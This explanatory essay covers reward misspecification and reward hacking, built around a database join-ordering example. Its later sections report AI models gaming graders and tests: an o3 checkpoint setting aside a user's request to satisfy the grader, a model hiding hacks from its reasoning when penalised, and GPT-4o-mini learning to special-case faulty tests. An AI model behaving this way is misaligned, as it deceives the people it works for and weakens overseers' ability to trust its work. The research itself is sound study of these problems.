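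When the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error earn the same average reward as queries without it, so policy gradient training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. The error can still become rarer by accident, for instance if it tends to occur alongside another mistake that lowers the reward.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues list four kinds of error that can leave the result unchanged:

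- Joins with tables that the query doesn't need.
- Unnecessary subqueries (queries nested inside other queries).
- Grouping rows where the query should simply remove duplicates.
- Reading the wrong column when it happens to contain the right value.

Hidden copies could expose the last of these, because the two columns may hold different values in an altered database. They can't expose an error that never affects the result. For example, a bad join order doesn't change what a query returns, so an execution reward gives the shop's customers-first and bushy plans the same score, however many databases it uses.

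The proposed solution is to add automatic warning signals to the reward. SQLens, an earlier system, provides 14 of them, including signals for needlessly complicated joins and conditions that match no rows.

| Signals | Share of faulty queries detected | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that use only the database | 45.5–59.6% | About 30 milliseconds |
| Five that call a language model | 19.2–29.6% | About 500 milliseconds |
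| All 14 | 64.7–89.2% | About 530 milliseconds |

The ranges cover four text-to-SQL systems. These percentages count queries that returned wrong answers, which an execution reward already penalises, so they don't measure how many of the silent errors the signals would catch. The signals also raise false alarms. For the most accurate of the four systems, nearly half the queries flagged for a complicated join had returned the right answer, and we can't tell from the flag alone whether the join was wasteful. The researchers recommend basing at least half the reward on the result, so that false alarms can't push a wrong query above a right one.

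The evidence about training comes from a simulation in which a simple policy makes join errors and filter errors at random. With an execution reward, the rate of join errors that never affected the result stayed at 20% after 2,000 steps, while the filter error rate fell from 30% to 0.4%. In a version where 30% of join errors did affect the result, the join error rate after 500 steps was 5.4% with the execution reward, 2.1% with accurate signals added and 3.3% with noisy ones. Nobody has trained a language model on the proposed reward, so it's unclear whether a model would learn to write better queries or just queries that don't trigger the signals.

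### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has a trusted reward function can compare a new one with it directly. This is useful in research on learned rewards, where the experimenter knows the true reward and wants to see how closely an algorithm has reproduced it.

Comparing the policies that two reward functions produce can fail to show that the rewards differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward will go to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it will go to C instead of B.

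Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work either, because two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as does *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, removes both kinds of difference before comparing. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

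C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state. Suppose a robot can be inside or outside a maze, and the first designer gives it a reward of 1 for every step that ends outside. A second designer adds a bonus of 5 for leaving and a penalty of 5 for going back in. Suppose also that there is no discounting and each position is equally likely. The standard form of a step's reward is then its original reward, plus the average reward for a step from the new position, minus the average for a step from the old position, minus the overall average.

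| Step | First reward | Second reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside to inside | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Inside to outside | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Outside to inside | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Outside to outside | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the robot's exit under the second reward, the calculation is 6 − 2 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

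This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The distance between the robot's two rewards is 0, but it would have been 0.34 without the conversion.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The proof assumes that the comparison includes the situations those policies would encounter. They tested the distance in a maze, using transitions from an agent that moved at random:

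| Reward used for training | Distance from the true reward | True return after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from examples of the true reward | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (two versions) | 0.57 and 0.78 | −27.3 and −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 |

Mirage was designed to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The random agent hardly ever got there, so the measured distance between the two rewards was tiny. An agent that mixed random movement with an expert's reached the spot more often, and the distance rose to 0.40. Any test that treats the reward as a black box has this limitation, because it can't predict the effect of rewards it never samples.

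Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC's guarantee because it depends on the size of the rewards, not on the gap between the best and worst policies. If that gap is small, the guarantee may allow a loss as large as the whole gap. STARC distances account for how the environment responds to actions. The paper proves that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to that gap. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for a successor called DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance.

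Calculating the distance between reward functions exactly is practical only in small environments, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes for EPIC, and estimates can be poor. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm, they got 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the opposite of the true reward furthest from it at 1.71.

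Small differences in distance may not predict how well a trained policy will perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the benchmarks' own rewards. Most were much closer to the benchmarks' rewards than random rewards were, but among them the distance had practically no correlation with the trained policies' performance (−0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another). One possible reason is that performance also depends on how easily the learner can learn from the reward, which these distances don't measure.

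Outside benchmarks, there is a more basic obstacle. A designer who had the true reward to compare against could simply train on it.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

Most designers use none of these methods. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward. Researchers behind eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight papers had used this kind of trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

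A reward function may suit only the learner its designer used. Booth and colleagues studied this problem in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function in this grid assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed one training setting and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward function that worked well with one setting was hardly more likely than any other to work well with a different one. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test. With one reward function, agents using the DDQN algorithm spent a total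 of 232,055 training steps fed, while agents using A2C spent 107.

A good result with one learner is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work with others. Testing the final reward with an algorithm the designer didn't use to tune it would reveal this problem, though it requires more training. It would also make comparisons between algorithms fairer, since a reward tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage.

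Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the same task. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of those 22, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Among all 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts, so even a perfect learner would have failed in those layouts.

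The most common cause was judging how good each situation was by itself, without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems sensible.

Suppose the food is nine steps away, and the agent eats for five steps before it gets thirsty and has to walk back. The trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −1.3. Staying at the water for the same 23 steps earns 6.9. The participant could have found the mistake by calculating these two returns before training an agent, but only 30% of the group mentioned that rewards accumulate.

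## Can the missing part of a reward be supplied?

The shop's designer tried the obvious repair, subtracting the logarithm of the cost from P, but the optimiser still chose slow plans for some queries. Adding a term also works only if the designer knows what is missing and can measure it. Other repairs are meant to get around these limits, but each has its own drawbacks.

### Rewarding the outcome

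A designer can reward the result that users care about instead of listing terms. For the shop's database, that means timing each query. Running time already reflects row counts, memory, disk reads and every kind of parallelism.

The main obstacle, as ReJOIN's developers found, is how long each measurement takes. If ReJOIN's plans had taken five minutes each, timing one plan in each of its 10,000 training episodes would have taken almost 35 days. Noise also makes small differences between plans hard to detect. Suppose two plans average 10.0 and 9.9 seconds, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of one second. The designer must run each plan about 800 times before the difference is twice its standard error.

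An outcome also arrives late. A query over 20 tables takes 19 joins, but the learner gets only one running time at the end, so it has to compare many plans to work out which join was the mistake. According to Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling, learning from sparse and delayed rewards can take hours, days or even years of training data.

Designers sometimes modify a reward based on outcomes even when the outcome is easy to measure. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries to help a search engine find better documents. The basic reward was a standard score between 0 and 1 for how well the first ten results rank the relevant documents. They considered this too weak a signal, partly because it gives the model no credit for choosing a good rewriting strategy. One of their modified rewards ranks the strategies by average score within each batch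 of attempts, then divides each attempt's score by the rank of its strategy. Compared with the plain score, this reward raised the final model's result from 0.378 to 0.397 on one benchmark and from 0.689 to 0.696 on another.

However, the modified reward can rank individual rewrites wrongly. Suppose one strategy produces two rewrites that score 0.6 each, and another produces one that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.1. The second strategy has the lower average, so its better rewrite receives 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, less than either rewrite from the first strategy.

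### A hint that cancels out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat an older distinction between a reward's role in defining the task and its possible role in leaving "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. Bread crumbs can accidentally change the task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for every step along a path and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the cyclist gains 1 point from every trip forward and back and does best by never reaching the goal.

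Randløv and Alstrøm, whose 1998 experiments Klassen quotes, rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Their method is the potential shaping that Gleave and colleagues' distance ignores. The potential Φ(s) is a rough figure for how promising a state is, and the hint for moving from s to s′ is

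F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns −1 + 3 and a step back earns −1 − 3. A trip forward and back then earns a total of −2, the same as without the hint.

To see why this works in general, add up the hints over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, counting later rewards for less:

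[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. The hint therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of hint is sure to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by characterising the full set of changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies.

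For join ordering, the potential can be the number of partial results that hold two or more tables. It is set to 0 at the start and the end, and there is no discounting. A bushy plan for four tables reaches a potential of 2 because it builds two partial results side by side.

| Join | Left-deep: potential afterwards | Left-deep: hint | Bushy: potential afterwards | Bushy: hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
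| First | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The hint adds to the bushy plan's reward early and subtracts the same amount at the last join, so only the cost term can make the two plans' total scores differ. For the query that selects 10,000 customers, −log₁₀(cost) plus the hint gives −6.04 for the customers-first plan and −6.75 for the bushy one. Multiplying the hint by 10 or 1,000 changes neither score. When P was a permanent bonus with a weight of 1, the bushy plan scored higher.

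The cancellation also limits how much the hint can help. The shop's learner compares the return of each complete episode with the average. Since the hint adds 0 to every return, the learner makes the same updates with or without it.

A hint can affect a method such as Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of the return from each action in each state, called Q-values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates if it receives no hints but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. In the join example, the state with two partial results would start with an estimate of 2 and the left-deep state with an estimate of 1. The learner would tend to try the bushy plan first, then correct its estimates as it observed the costs.

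Klassen explains that the best potential is the highest return still available from each state. Nobody knows this return in advance, but a rough estimate can serve. For example, in a grid where each step incurs a penalty of 1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, a reasonable estimate is −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal.

A database's cost model already provides an estimate of this kind. The designer could reward measured running time and use the negative of the estimated cost of finishing the plan as the potential. PostgreSQL's bad estimates, such as an estimate of one row where there are 11,128, might then mislead the learner early in training, but they wouldn't change which plan is best.

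In practice the gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that this kind of shaping sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, though the results depended less on how the designer scaled the hints. Taylor and colleagues add that the method needs a well-defined potential, which a designer may not have.

Potential-based shaping also cannot repair an incomplete reward, because it preserves the ranking of policies. If the designer adds it to P, the bushy plan still ranks first on the purchases query.

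### Staying close to trusted behaviour

People often behave well in ways that no reward function mentions. Human drivers don't park on a motorway ramp to raise the average speed, for example. Laidlaw and colleagues use such behaviour to make up for what the proxy omits, by penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy. Their theorem says how much the true return must at least improve:

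true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. As in their definition of reward hacking, r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and the σs are their standard deviations. The distance χ² (chi-squared) compares how often each policy takes each action in each state:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ] − 1

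Here μ is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If the new policy behaves exactly like the base policy, every ratio is 1 and the distance is 0.

Whenever the part of the theorem in square brackets is positive, the true return has risen, even if nobody has measured it. The theorem suggests that the learner should maximise

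proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

A proxy that correlates closely with the true reward needs only a small penalty.

The careless cleaning robot, for example, cleans each of three rooms half the time, and the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If we treat a whole session as one action, r is 0.82 and λ is 0.41.

| New policy | Proxy return | χ² | Penalised score | Guaranteed minimum change in true return | Actual change |
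|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom 60% of the time, kitchen 50% | 1.2 | 0.08 | 1.08 | +0.13 | +0.2 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen 50% | 2.0 | 3 | 1.29 | +0.44 | +1.0 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen never | 2.0 | 7 | 0.92 | −0.12 | +0.5 |

The last two policies have the same proxy return, so the proxy alone does not favour cleaning the kitchen. The penalty does, because giving up the kitchen takes the robot further from its old behaviour and earns no extra proxy return. The last row also shows that the guarantee is cautious, since it allows for a small loss where the owner in fact gains.

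The penalty that language model developers already use, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, because small changes in action can add up. In their diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the base policy, yet it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also replace KL with χ², which penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If the new policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, χ² averages the ratio itself, 100, while KL averages its logarithm, 4.6.

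They tested the penalties in the same five settings where training on the proxy alone had led to reward hacking. The table shows median true returns (higher is better).

| Setting | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
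| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions. The new penalty prevented hacking in every setting. In traffic control and insulin dosing, it also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic setting, it closed only 11%. Staying near the base policy prevented hacking there but gave the learner little information about how to improve.

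These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths for each one and reported the strength with the best true return, which a designer normally can't measure. Calculating λ from the formula has the same problem, since r depends on the true reward. A designer could estimate r by having people carefully judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The χ² penalty on occupancy did at least work over a wider range of strengths.

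The method is also harder to run because the distance between occupancy measures can't be calculated directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the distance from its output.

The choice of base policy matters too, because the guarantee covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. If PostgreSQL always picks the same plan for a query, every other plan is infinitely far from it by this measure. A learned optimiser would need a more varied base policy, such as one that chooses at random among the plans from Bao's hint sets.

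### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how people write rewards. A designer thinks of some training situations and picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but it may say little about others, such as a type of terrain the designer never considered. *Inverse reward design* works backwards from the reward to the objectives the designer might have had. By Bayes' rule,

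P(objective | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | objective, training situations) × P(objective)

The agent then plans cautiously in new situations, avoiding actions that would be very bad under an objective that is still plausible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, this helped reduce side effects and reward hacking.

Suppose the shop's designer writes P after testing it only on the recall query, for which the bushy plan has both the highest P and the lowest cost. P would have satisfied a designer who wanted parallelism as well as one who wanted few rows. If the agent considers both objectives equally likely beforehand, it has no reason to favour either after seeing P. The next table shows how much each plan loses on new queries compared with the better plan under each objective, with cost again on a logarithmic scale.

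| New query | Plan | Loss if the designer wants a high P | Loss if the designer wants few rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of 100 customers | Customers-first | 1 | 0 |
| | Bushy | 0 | 2.66 |
| Purchases of 10,000 customers | Customers-first | 1 | 0 |
| | Bushy | 0 | 0.71 |

An agent that minimises its worst loss picks the customers-first plan for 100 customers, which avoids the disaster that P alone would cause. For 10,000 customers it picks the bushy plan, which takes five times as long. This comparison treats one extra parallel join as worth ten times as many rows, a trade-off the designer never endorsed. The inference keeps both objectives, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

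*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the method's assumptions. In the training environment, the designer's reward must lead to behaviour that is nearly optimal under the true objective. The agent must know which other rewards the designer could have written and how it would behave under the one the designer chose. It also needs a prior over true objectives and a practical way to update it. If that prior leaves out the number of rows, inference cannot recover it.

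The assumption about training can easily be false. Suppose the designer had included purchases queries in training but never checked how long they took. The agent would reason that anyone who wanted few rows would have noticed and rejected P, so it would mistake the designer's oversight for a preference for parallelism.

Writing separate rewards for separate situations gives the agent more evidence of what the designer wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that designers wrote independently for several environments, and reports that this reduces the designers' work and improves performance. The shop's designer might write P for recall queries and −log₁₀(cost) for purchases queries. Wanting few rows would explain both choices, while wanting parallelism would explain only the first.

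### Patches that move the problem

Many designers take the simpler approach of penalising whatever the learner did wrong. When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier work on search queries, the model soon learned to copy the user's query. Copying scored 0.663 on one benchmark, and even sensible rewrites often did worse. The researchers subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the output was identical to the input, and changed the instructions to encourage new rewrites. With these changes and the rewriting strategies, a model trained on the plain search score reached 0.689.

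Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking. Under Ng's test, however, the fault lies mostly with the learner, because better rewrites existed and scored higher. The penalty pushed the learner to look for them. But when the user's original query is already the best one, the penalised reward is higher for a slightly worse query, or for the same query with a trivial change such as an extra comma. Because each episode is a single step, a potential-based hint would be the same for every rewrite, so it would neither have this side effect nor discourage copying.

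Training can also hide a problem instead of removing it if the reward depends on evidence of the problem. This happened in the Google training run that Cheng describes, where the reward also affected the model's written reasoning. Signs of hacking became more common, but the model mentioned hacking less.

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut always earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. If 0.5 is subtracted whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, less than honest work. A shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

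If the signs of hacking in Google's run are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Making the reward depend on the reasoning therefore probably led the model to leave more hacks unmentioned, but it didn't necessarily cause the extra hacking.

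A safer patch stops the shortcut from increasing the reward. Rai and colleagues did this for stored answers by adding altered databases to their reward, so the answers no longer matched once the data changed.

### Goals that no such reward can express

All these repairs assume that a suitable reward function exists. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Abel and colleagues tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier.

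Some rewards that appear to need a history can be supplied one step at a time. To reward P, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every join of two original tables. Each of those joins starts a separate branch, and the total equals P. This works even though the compact state doesn't record how the plan built its partial results, such as two results of four tables each in a plan for eight tables.

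Other goals have no such translation. Suppose the shop runs two large queries every night and has enough memory for one bushy plan but not for two. The designer wants exactly one of the queries to use a bushy plan and doesn't mind which. The learner's state describes only the current query. Let the rewards be *a* for a left-deep plan and *b* for a bushy plan on the first query, and *c* and *d* for the same plans on the second. The acceptable combinations earn *b* + *c* and *a* + *d*, and the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable totals, so the acceptable combinations can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

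Abel and colleagues give an example of the same form, in which an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In another of their examples, an agent in a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward.

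If the environment is finite and fully known and the designer can list the acceptable policies, an efficient algorithm can check whether any reward expresses the goal and return one if it exists. Even when a goal can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, which limits how far a designer can combine rewards from separate situations.

Adding information to the state often solves the problem. If the state records which plan the shop's learner chose for the first query, the designer can reward the opposite choice for the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves one of their counterexamples with a richer state. But adding information can greatly increase the number of states. Twenty queries with two possible plans each have more than a million possible histories, and the learner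 needs experience of enough of them to generalise.

A designer may also want to combine several goals by a rule other than a weighted sum. Suppose the shop wants the lowest average running time, as long as no more than 1% of queries take over 20 seconds. It has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Average time | Queries over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 seconds | 3% |
| B | 12.0 seconds | 1% |
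| C | 12.5 seconds | 0% |

B is the right choice, because A breaks the limit and C is slower. If the reward subtracts w seconds for each percentage point of slow queries, B scores higher than A only if w is more than 1, and higher than C only if w is less than 0.5. No value of w therefore gives B the highest score.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if any Markov reward ranks all possible policies as the designer wants, some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Limits like the shop's therefore almost never have an equivalent reward. The same goes for strict priorities, where a second goal matters only when the first is tied, and for maximising the worst of several results. Risk aversion is another case, since a designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. So is the instruction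 to remain *able* to return to the starting point, which concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does.

Skalse and Abate also show that a designer can always write a reward that makes any one fixed, non-random policy optimal, so the result is less damaging than it may sound. But the designer has to know that policy beforehand. Training in a complex environment also tends to end with an imperfect policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

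For goals like these, Skalse and Abate suggest specialised learning algorithms that handle several rewards or conditions directly. The shop could give such an algorithm its 1% limit without converting that limit into a weight. Laidlaw and colleagues caution that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A designer who forgot about slow queries when writing the reward could forget them again when writing the limits.

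## Is the reward still to blame when the learner knows what was meant?

The shop's learner could not have known what its designer wanted, because it saw only tables, joins and values of P, none of which contained information about speed. A language model usually has more information because the user states the goal in words, but it may still cheat.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy saved partway through training. A user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the *grader*, the automated process that scores answers, rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Misunderstanding can't explain this response, but the researchers picked the transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

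The specification account still blames the reward. Its argument has two premises:

1. Training makes a behaviour more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives.
2. The cheat earned more reward than honest work.

It concludes that the reward explains the cheat.

On this view, what the learner knows makes no difference. Suppose the shop's designer adds a note to every state, in which she asks for as few rows as possible. The bushy plan still earns 2 and the customers-first plan still earns 1, so training still favours the bushy plan, and a learner that could read the note would learn to ignore it.

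The first premise describes how policy gradient methods work, although it applies only to behaviour the learner tries. The second is a factual claim about a particular training run, and outsiders can rarely check it. If they infer it from the cheating, the argument is circular.

### Habits and goals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a learner trained on reward doesn't usually come to pursue reward as a goal, at least with policy gradient methods. Turner counts a learner as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one.

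Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes the robot more likely to repeat its recent decisions. The robot's network is recognising rubbish and steering its arm when it makes those decisions, so training strengthens those processes. Later the robot realises it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because none of its habits developed from thinking about the button. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

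Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to do so. Some algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs don't apply to real-world agents, which can't try everything, since a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

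If Turner is right, reward hacking is not evidence that a system wants reward. The shop's trained learner doesn't use P when it plans a query. If the designer stopped training and deleted P, the learner would keep choosing the bushy plan, which is more like a habit than a desire for reward.

But P still caused the habit, because each time the learner tried the bushy plan, P made that plan more likely. The specification account requires only that causal link. Turner also advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to concentrate on what training builds inside the learner. That advice doesn't suit the shop, where the learner can easily try all five plans and does end up maximising P. It makes more sense for a system that will try only a tiny fraction of what it could do.

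The essay allows for exceptions. If the training tasks are varied enough, all of them might strengthen thoughts about reward, whereas only mazes strengthen the skill of solving mazes. Turner also hadn't yet analysed learners that start out as language models.

### Cheating that nobody rewarded

If training strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action, a reward that scores every action correctly could still teach something unwanted. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which a high reward for a behaviour reinforces whatever motivation produced it.

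*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) reports an experiment on this idea, which Turner suggested. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, and they counted any such program as a hack. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time.
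2. They selected honest answers from ten attempts per problem and removed any remaining hacks, using a language model as a judge and checking many answers by hand. This left 146 answers.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these answers, reasoning included, but deleted the instruction about passing the tests.
4. They tested the model on new problems from the same collection.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original, although every answer it had learned from was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training data, the model hacked less often than before.

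The reasoning probably explains the difference. It mentioned the tests in 50% of the 146 answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one case, the model considered adding code to work around the faulty tests and then wrote a correct program. Such reasoning is a response to the instruction to pass the tests when that instruction is present, but without it the model learns to think about getting past the tests unasked.

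The same 146 answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In all four models, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers take this as evidence against a purely *subliminal* effect, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They expected that effect only when both models share the same base model.

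In this experiment, then, hacking could grow even when training rewarded no hacks. The experiment covered only one kind of programming problem and a multiple-choice version of it, and the model learned by imitating selected answers, not by reinforcement learning. The model also got the idea of hacking from an instruction that encouraged it. One commenter compared the method to a known technique that builds a prompt's effects into a model by collecting answers written under the prompt and then training on them without it. Others suggested training on the programs alone to test whether the effect depends on the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but reported no such test. They also wrote that the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

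The labels were perfect only in that they were correct about the final programs. Some of the 146 answers would have failed if the labels had also covered the reasoning, so a defender of the specification account could call the original labels incomplete. But rewarding the right reasoning is risky, since a model may simply stop writing down its shortcuts, as in Google's small training run.

### Learning to please the grader

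A language model might also learn more generally to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model that skips difficult tests no matter who is grading has a hacking habit but isn't necessarily seeking reward.

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on fictional memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers coding style A and users prefer style B. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

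gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test. The documents give users the opposite preference to the grader's because otherwise a model trying to help users might adopt style A on the assumption that they like it too.

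The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weaknesses in its training.

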